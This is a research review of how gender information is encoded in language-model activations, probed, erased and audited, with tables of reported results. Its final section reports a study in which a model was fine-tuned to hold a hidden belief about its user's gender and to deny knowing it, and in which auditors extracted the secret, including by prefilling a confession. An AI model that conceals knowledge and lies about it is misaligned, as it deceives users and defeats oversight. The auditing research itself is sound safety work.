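*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studied text in which the writer describes someone else. It used 8,992 letters for applicants to a US anaesthesiology training programme, who had reported their own gender. The researchers replaced names with placeholders and changed every explicitly male word on a long list to its female counterpart, so that all letters used "she". DistilBERT's accuracy at predicting the applicant's gender fell from 99.9% to 63.3%.

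The abstract cites accuracy of "up to 68%" after such changes as evidence of substantial leakage, but always answering "male" would do slightly better, because 6,205 of the letters, or 69%, were for men. The table compares this rule with the trained models. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, as in the detection tests, so a model that ignores the text scores 50%.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
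|---|---|---|---|
| Always "male" | 69.0% | 50.0% | 0.408 |
| DistilBERT | 63.3% | 57.3% | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa | 61.0% | 55.0% | 0.553 |
| Llama 2 | 61.2% | 56.3% | 0.561 |
| Llama 2, words chosen by SHAP also removed | 69.0% | 50.0% | 0.408 |
| Llama 2, words chosen by TF-IDF also removed | 68.5% | 49.7% | 0.407 |

Only the last two rows have results near 68%. For these rows, Alexander and colleagues had removed more words that seemed to indicate gender. They chose the words with SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution to a prediction, or TF-IDF, which measures how distinctive a word is of one group of letters. The first of these rows has the same three scores as the "always male" rule, and the second has almost the same scores. Llama 2 had apparently stopped distinguishing between the letters, and its accuracy rose because most applicants were men.

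The other models did detect some gender information. DistilBERT's balanced accuracy was 57.3%, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points on about 900 test letters, so it was slightly better than chance. This is much weaker than the results for biographies. All the letters concern the same medical specialty, which removes most differences in occupation, and the list of removed words included ones such as "father" and "sorority". The letters also differ from biographies in other ways and were far fewer, so we can't attribute the lower accuracy to the better list alone.

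It is less certain which words the models used than how accurate they were. SHAP associated "humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" with women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" with men. Alexander and colleagues also masked words one at a time and counted how often DistilBERT's prediction changed. Masking "leadership" changed it from male to female about nine times and from female to male three times, so they infer that the word suggests a man. Yet in their TF-IDF analysis, "leadership" was more distinctive of letters for women. The counts are small, and a word's effect on a model can differ from its frequency, so neither result justifies calling "leadership" a male word.

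Scrubbing can also introduce a cue to gender. The terms "identifi" and "identifier" were among the most distinctive of women's letters, and they seem to come from the placeholder for names. Writers may have named women more often, or the software may have recognised women's names more reliably. Either way, a latent that activates on the placeholder could help to predict gender, although the placeholder means nothing outside this dataset.

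### Writing style and the name at the end

Gender information may also lie in how a text is written. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied requests to chatbots for emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests, one with more of the features that earlier research associates with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and one that avoided them. They also added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name.

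Linear probes trained on the averaged token vectors from each layer of Llama 3.2 3B were most accurate at layer 5, where accuracy was 0.988 for style and 0.717 for the gender of the name.

The 98.8% accuracy measures how well the probe distinguishes two kinds of GPT-4 rewrites. It doesn't show that the model can recognise women's writing that accurately, because each original request appears in both versions, so the original writer's gender can't help predict the label. Human raters found the versions with women-associated features less natural, giving them an average realism of 3.35 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for the other versions and 4.37 for real requests. The probe may partly detect GPT-4's overuse of hedges in those versions.

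The name probe could also have learned to recognise individual names without finding anything that female names share. The experiment used only ten names for each gender, and a random split of the data would put the same names in the training and test sets. Testing the probe on names left out of training would be more informative.

In their abstract, Van Koevering and Field place explicit gender cues in "the same representational space" as style and suggest that the two share mechanisms. Later, they describe the two as occupying "largely orthogonal subspaces". These descriptions could both be true in a weak sense, since a single layer's vectors can contain two perpendicular directions, but then the shared layer would not be evidence of a shared mechanism. They infer the separation from the style probe working about equally well with male and female names (0.976 and 0.978). The angle between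 the two probes' weight vectors would be more direct evidence, but it would need a baseline, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

Requests with women-associated style features also generally received simpler and less formal answers, while names had no significant effect. The test with names used GPT-4, but the probes used Llama, so the probes can't explain the result for names. The safest label for the style direction is "hedged, collective and expressive requests", because "female" would add a claim about writers that the experiment didn't test.

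### When "she" is present but has little effect

Klein and colleagues tested whether a gender marker changes the vector of a nearby word, rather than what remains after markers are removed, as in the studies above. They trained a Dutch version of BERT from scratch and used the vectors of clearly male and female words to find a gender direction. They then projected onto it the vectors of occupations in short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber").

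If the model used the pronoun to update its representation of the occupation, "loodgieter" ("plumber") should have moved to the female side, but often it didn't. The projections matched the pronoun far more often when the occupation fitted the stereotype than when it didn't. Occupation terms that can refer to either gender systematically fell on the male side, even when the sentence was explicitly about a woman.

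The model may still encode the information that the plumber was a woman, either in the vector for "zij" or in other directions in the vector for "loodgieter". Klein and colleagues limit their conclusion to the direction they probed. Grammar may also contribute to the result. Many Dutch job titles that now apply to everyone were historically male, while separate female forms refer only to women, so a male projection can reflect the form of the word as well as a stereotype about the work.

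The ranking of top-activating examples depends on which token supplies the score. If researchers rank sentences by the vector for the occupation word, "She is a plumber" could appear near the male end of a gender direction. If they rank them by the highest-scoring token, the same sentence could appear near the female end because of "she". A reader who sees the sentences but not the tokens that produced the scores could draw opposite conclusions about the direction from the two lists.

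## Tests that separate gender from correlated vocabulary

A researcher can use a crossed design to separate the effect of gender words from that of occupational vocabulary. Suppose the top-activating examples of a latent direction seem to be about women. The researcher writes 50 short biographies for each of the four combinations of female or male words with vocabulary from one of two occupations, then averages the projection scores within each combination.

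| | Dietitian vocabulary | Engineering vocabulary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She" | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| "He" | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.4 | |

In these invented results, the pronoun adds 0.4 and the vocabulary adds 2.2, so the direction responds mainly to dietetics. Someone who read only the most strongly activating examples from a natural corpus would probably label it "women". In the Bios dataset, 92.8% of dietitians are women, so 18 or 19 of the top 20 biographies would be about women even if the pronoun had no effect.

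The two effects add up here, but the pronoun's effect could also depend on the vocabulary. If "he" with dietitian vocabulary scored 0.6 instead of 2.6, changing "he" to "she" would raise the score by 2.4 in biographies of dietitians and by 0.4 in biographies of engineers. The average gender effect of 1.4 would describe neither group, and the best label would be "women who are dietitians".

### Pronoun swaps, matched occupations and conflict cases

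Researchers can also run a pronoun swap on existing biographies. They replace every explicit gender marker with its counterpart, run the model again and compare the scores. Everything else in the text stays the same, so the change in score is the effect of the markers in that text. The swap has to be complete, because a biography with "he" in one sentence and "her" in the next tests something else. Researchers also have to measure the score at or after a swapped marker, because in a model that reads from left to right, a pronoun can't affect the vectors of earlier tokens. Changing "she" to "he" in "The dietitian said she was late" leaves the vector for "dietitian" unchanged, whatever the direction represents.

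Researchers can also compute the direction from such pairs. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, built an agent with tools for searching and manipulating activation vectors. To find a gender direction, the agent writes 25 pairs such as "The doctor said she would call back" and the same sentence with "he". It then subtracts the average vector at "he" from the average vector at "she". Every profession appears once with each pronoun, so the professions largely cancel out. They wouldn't if the averages came from natural biographies.

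They tested the same method on ten other concepts, and some of these tests used close negatives. In those tests, a text that expressed the concept outscored one that avoided it about 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the SAE latent whose description had defined the concept. Both figures are rough because each concept had only two to eight close negatives.

A researcher can avoid the editing that swaps require by comparing natural biographies of women and men in the same occupation, then averaging the differences over occupations. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 dietitians and 1,000 software engineers, with the same shares of women as in Bios (92.8% and 16.2%), and the scores follow the first table. Women then average 2.67 and men 0.57, a gap of 2.10. Within each occupation the gap is only 0.4, so about four fifths of the overall gap comes from women and men having different occupations.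 Matching on occupation still leaves differences in specialty and workplace, like those that predicted gender among nurses.

The most informative texts are conflict cases, in which the two explanations make opposite predictions. Biographies of male dietitians should score low if the direction represents women and high if it represents dietetics. A researcher has to look for such cases deliberately, because male dietitians and female engineers make up only 234 of the 2,000 biographies in the corpus above, and few of the female engineers would appear in a list of top examples.

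Swapping the gender markers in a biography that mentions maternity leave or a women's college can produce a sentence the model would rarely have seen in training. The model's activation vectors may then change because the text is odd, not because the gender is different. Vocabulary is harder to swap than pronouns, because no single engineering word corresponds to "nutrition", and a rewritten biography may also differ in length and tone. One check is to make equally odd edits that leave gender alone and measure how much the score changes. If gender swaps and comparisons of unedited biographies within one occupation show similar effects, the odd wording probably isn't the cause.

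### SHIFT: removing latents after reading their examples

Crossed data can also test whether people label latents correctly from examples. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to use such labels to repair a classifier. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn profession, gender, or both, and no one could tell which from the training labels.

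Their method, SHIFT, first looks for the SAE latents that the classifier depends on. The effect of a latent with activation $a$ is the change in the classifier's error measure $m$ when $a$ becomes zero. Gradients give an approximation without a separate run for every latent:

$$\text{effect} = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x) \approx -a \cdot \overline{\nabla_a m}$$

The bar means the gradient is averaged over ten points between zero and $a$. Marks and colleagues kept the 67 latents with large effects. For each one, they read the texts from the Pile that activated it most and the tokens whose probability changed most when they removed that latent. They set to zero the 55 latents they judged irrelevant to the profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.

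The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column in the table shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender if "nurse" counts as "woman". A classifier that used only the profession would score 50% in that column. The conflict groups are the female professors and male nurses. A wrong answer about their profession matches their gender, so with equal groups their average accuracy is the profession figure minus the gender figure plus 50.

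| Method | Profession | Gender | Conflict groups (calculated) | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 84.2% | 62.9% |
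| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The original classifier correctly labeled 99% of male professors and female nurses but only a quarter of the conflict cases (female professors and male nurses), so it relied mostly on gender. Removing the 55 latents raised its accuracy on conflict cases to 84.5%. The concept bottleneck, an alternative that classifies texts by how close their vectors are to a set of named concepts, did less well.

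The comparison with the labelled choice is the best evidence that the readers understood the latents. For the labelled choice, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find and remove the 55 latents that mattered most for predicting gender. Nobody could have done this from the training data without those labels, yet the readers' choices gave the same accuracy on profession. The worst-group figure for the labelled choice is puzzling, because if one conflict group scored 62.9% and the two averaged 84.2%, the other would have to exceed 100%. The readers' apparent advantage on that measure therefore deserves little weight.

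Retraining the classifier on the original confounded data provides a further check. Gender still predicted every label in that data, so the classifier could have relied on gender again if much of the gender information had remained easy to use. Instead, its accuracy on the conflict cases rose.

The result supports the 55 judgements as a group but doesn't show that each description is accurate. A reader only had to decide whether a latent concerned the difference between professors and nurses, which is easier than saying exactly what the latent responds to. The readers also saw each latent's effect on the output, so they weren't relying on top examples alone. They had built the confounded dataset themselves, so they knew the unwanted signal in advance, although the method doesn't in principle require this.

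How much SHIFT gains over editing the text is also unclear. The gender labels in Bios come from pronouns, so latents for "she" and "he" may account for much of the improvement. The results don't include the obvious comparison of deleting the pronouns before training.

### Automated versions and incomplete removal

SHIFT needs a person to read every latent. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates it in two ways in order to compare SAEs. One version takes the latents that contribute most to the biased classifier and has a language model decide which are unrelated to the profession. The other trains a separate probe to predict gender and removes the latents that contribute most to that probe. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

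$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy at predicting profession, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly to predict profession. By this measure, the original SHIFT result would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and the 55 neurons would score 0.44.

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses the version with the gender probe to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge. In human and automated checks, the latents the probe selected generally fitted the target concept. But this version doesn't test whether anyone can recognise a gender latent from its examples, and it needs the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. A probe trained on data in which most nurses are women may also select a nursing latent, and removing that latent will make the profession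 harder to predict. The SAE would then get a low score even if it had separate latents for gender and nursing.

Neurons were a clearer failure. Marks and colleagues abandoned the neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons and so couldn't decide which to remove. The recent work on neurons suggests that better tools might make them easier to interpret. Even when labels guided the choice, removing 55 neurons left the classifier strongly dependent on gender. A neuron may be a smaller unit than a latent, though, so removing equal numbers of each isn't necessarily a fair comparison.

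SAEs can also miss gender information. The SAEs in the original study left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and ablating latents can't remove information that the SAE didn't capture. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which trained specialised SAEs to capture rare concepts, repeated the analysis of the biography classifier and marked parts of this unexplained remainder as causally relevant. A low score after ablation can therefore mean that the reader chose the wrong latents, that the SAE mixed gender with profession, or that some of the gender information was never in the latents.

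### Erasing gender from the activation vectors

Concept erasure changes the vectors so that a probe can no longer predict gender, and nobody has to name the directions it removes. Jourdan and colleagues compared their method, TaCo, with three earlier ones on Bios.

Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear gender classifier with weights $w$ and removes the component of every vector along $w$:

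$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

It then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats the process, because other directions may also predict gender. Ravfogel's group later proposed RLACE, which searches for the projection that most reduces the accuracy of the best possible linear classifier. LEACE, by Belrose and colleagues (2023), computes its edit without a search. It makes the average vector for women equal the average vector for men while changing the vectors as little as possible.

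When the vectors for women and men have the same average, a linear probe can't separate the two groups, but some nonlinear probes still can. Suppose the women's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a network that can approximate multiplication can predict gender perfectly.

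TaCo instead deletes components, starting with those that rank highest for gender relative to occupation. Jourdan and colleagues then trained two kinds of new probe, a logistic regression (linear) and a two-layer network (nonlinear), on the edited vectors from four models. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | What the researchers removed | Linear probe | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
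| RLACE | 1 to 500 dimensions | Hides gender very well | Can still recover gender |
| LEACE | One fixed edit | Hides gender very well | Can still recover gender |
| INLP | 200 to 750 dimensions | About equal to TaCo with PCA | Weaker than TaCo |
| TaCo with PCA | 1 to 19 of 20 components | About equal to INLP | Best balance of gender removed and occupation kept |
| TaCo with SVD | 1 to 19 of 20 components | – | Slightly behind PCA |
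| TaCo with ICA | 1 to 19 of 20 components | Less effective | Less effective |

The dimensions are for the three models with 768-dimensional vectors. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for finding statistically independent components, which need not be perpendicular.

Jourdan and colleagues argue that no classifier can recover what TaCo removes, because TaCo destroys the information instead of hiding it from linear probes. This is true of a deleted coefficient that the remaining ones don't duplicate, but the remaining components may still contain gender information. RoBERTa's professor component, for example, had some importance for gender but was among the last that TaCo would delete.

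Part of TaCo's advantage may also come from compression. Keeping 20 components discards 748 of the 768 dimensions before any component is selected for its relation to gender. The plots start with one component deleted, so they don't show how much gender information the two-layer network could recover from all 20. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much the ranking contributes.

Erasing gender successfully doesn't require understanding the directions removed, since TaCo worked best with the PCA components that the researchers couldn't interpret.

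### The limit set by occupation

If a vector still reveals someone's occupation, a probe can use the occupation to guess their gender. The best it can do is guess the more common gender in each occupation $o$, which gives an accuracy of

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max\{P(\text{woman} \mid o),\ P(\text{man} \mid o)\}.$$

This rule is right about 928 of the 1,000 dietitians and 838 of the 1,000 software engineers in the corpus, or 88.3% of people. An erasure method can't push gender accuracy below that as long as the vectors still identify the two occupations perfectly.

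For all 28 occupations in Bios, the figure is 62%. Real occupation classifiers make mistakes, so the limit for their vectors may differ slightly, but 62% is a reasonable target. A probe that still reaches 62% may have found nothing about gender beyond the occupation. If the test set has equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, the limit falls to 50%. This is why the classifier trained on balanced data in the SHIFT experiment could be 93.0% accurate on profession and match gender only 49.4% of the time.

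This limit applies to top-activating examples too. After a perfect erasure, a direction for dietetics would still rank dietitians first, and because 92.8% of them are women, the list would look just as female as before.

Fitting an erasure method to unbalanced data can also remove information about occupation along with gender. Along the invented direction, women scored 2.10 higher than men on average in the unbalanced corpus, but only 0.4 of that gap came from the pronoun. LEACE would reduce the whole gap to zero. If it left the difference between dietitians and engineers at 2.2, female dietitians would have to score about 1.7 below male dietitians for the averages to match. More likely, it would also shrink the occupational difference. A researcher who wants to erase gender but keep occupation should therefore fit the method to equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, then repeat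 the crossed test. The pronoun effect should fall from 0.4 to about zero while the vocabulary effect stays near 2.2.

### The dispute over subspace interventions

A researcher can also replace the component of a text's activation along a direction with the component from another text, instead of removing the direction. If the model then continues a man's biography with "her", the direction seems to represent gender. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that this conclusion can be wrong even when the intervention works.

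An invented case with two coordinates shows the problem. The first is 1 after "she" and −1 after "he", but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second coordinate to choose between "his" and "her", but it is zero in all ordinary text. The vectors are therefore (1, 0) for a text with "she" and (−1, 0) for one with "he". Now take the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and give the "he" text the "she" text's projection score:

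$$(-1, 0) + \big[v \cdot (1, 0) - v \cdot (-1, 0)\big]\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the model writes "her". Replacing either coordinate alone would have no effect, because the model ignores the first and the second is the same in both texts. The intervention combined a coordinate that encodes gender but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but doesn't normally encode gender. Makelov and colleagues reported the same pattern in two real tasks, identifying who receives something in a sentence and recalling facts. They also described a case where the method found a direction that the model does use, so they didn't reject such interventions altogether.

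In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also cover explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions in the real tasks to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

The two sides disagree about how to define the problem and how often to expect it, but the invented case is still possible. One check is to split the direction into the part that can affect later layers and the part that cannot, then repeat the intervention with the first part alone. If the effect disappears, the original intervention is weak evidence about how the model normally represents gender. A direction that passes this check could still represent occupation, since making the model represent the person as a dietitian may also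 raise the probability of "her". The intervention therefore also needs the crossed texts, with some donors that differ only in pronoun and others that differ only in vocabulary.

Setting an SAE latent to zero is less prone to this problem, because the latent is usually zero anyway. But zeroing 55 latents at once can still produce combinations of activations that never occur in ordinary text.

### Auditing a model's belief about its user

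In the studies described so far, the text states or hints at a person's gender. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, instead trained models to assume that the user was a woman or a man, then tested whether an auditor could find out which. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions and answers that fitted one gender. For example, when asked how much iron the user needs, one version gives the figure for most women and the other gives the lower figure for men. Another 225 examples trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender and not to confuse it with its own. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation so that the secret wouldn't dominate the activations.

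The auditor was a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. The questions were either ordinary ones, on subjects such as posture and sleep, or direct ones that asked for the user's gender. For each question, the auditor received the model's answer and information from the activations at first-person pronouns such as "my". In the SAE version, the researchers ranked the latents by average activation, giving less weight to those often active in ordinary text, and took the top 200. The auditor filtered the descriptions of these latents, then predicted the user's gender from those that remained.

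| Information given to the auditor | Ordinary questions | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 51.8% | 50.5% |
| SAE descriptions | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| Tokens closest to the SAE directions | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Next-token predictions from a middle layer | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| Answer to a prompt that begins the confession | – | 95.5% |

Accuracy was 50.0% with descriptions from the original Gemma model, so the signal came from the fine-tuning. The paper says tokens are generally better evidence than descriptions, but descriptions did far better for gender. Starting the model's reply with a statement that it was about to reveal the gender worked even better, and required no access to the model's activations.

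The auditor's instructions for filtering were to keep only latents with "STRONG and EXPLICIT gender indicators", such as pronouns, names, titles and biological terms, and to exclude any doubtful ones. This avoids guessing a gender from a stereotype, but it also excludes correlated vocabulary. In the training data, the answer about choosing an outfit describes a woman who spends time coordinating colours and a man who chooses something practical in a few minutes. Fine-tuning could have strengthened a latent for fashion advice, and the filter would have discarded it. The prompt for the final guess lists stereotypically gendered interests as evidence to consider, but the filter should already have removed latents for those interests.

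The rule also relies on each description being accurate. A latent that responds to nursing passes if it is labelled "women", and one that responds to "she" fails if it is labelled "nursing". The auditor didn't follow the rule strictly either. The descriptions that passed included "instances of the pronoun 'I'" and a reference to ageing, neither of which states a gender. The published lists include only what passed, so readers can't tell from them whether the auditor rejected anything useful.

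Balasubramanian and Feizi audited the same models in 2026. They applied the direction from their he/she sentence pairs to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at first-person pronouns. They took a positive score to mean "female", which was right 94% of the time. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activation vectors, was right 91% of the time, and an SAE with the same filter was right 72% of the time. Without the filter, the SAE's accuracy fell to chance. The discarded latents may still have contained information about gender, since the guesser was a small language model that had to find a few useful descriptions among many irrelevant ones.

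The SAE's accuracy was only 58% on direct questions, which implies about 86% on ordinary ones. This roughly matches the earlier audit on ordinary questions but is much worse on direct ones. The cause of that difference isn't clear, because the two studies used different layers and guessers, and the guesser in the second study didn't see the model's answer.

The 94% is good evidence that the direction detects more than the word "she", because the direction comes from third-person pronouns but also works on "I" and "my". But the test uses many questions on only one female and one male fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may shift all of a model's vectors similarly, so the questions may not be independent tests. If the two models' shifts were unrelated to gender, a random direction would still give both models the right sign about a quarter of the time. Testing more fine-tuned models and comparing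 the result with random directions would make the evidence much stronger.

None of these models separates the user's gender from the vocabulary that tends to go with it, because the training answers contain both. Cywiński and colleagues note that their method could also teach a model the user's occupation. Researchers could therefore train several models for each combination of woman or man and dietitian or engineer, with answers that avoid other stereotypes. If an audit then identified the user as a woman in the models for male dietitians, it would be detecting occupation rather than gender.
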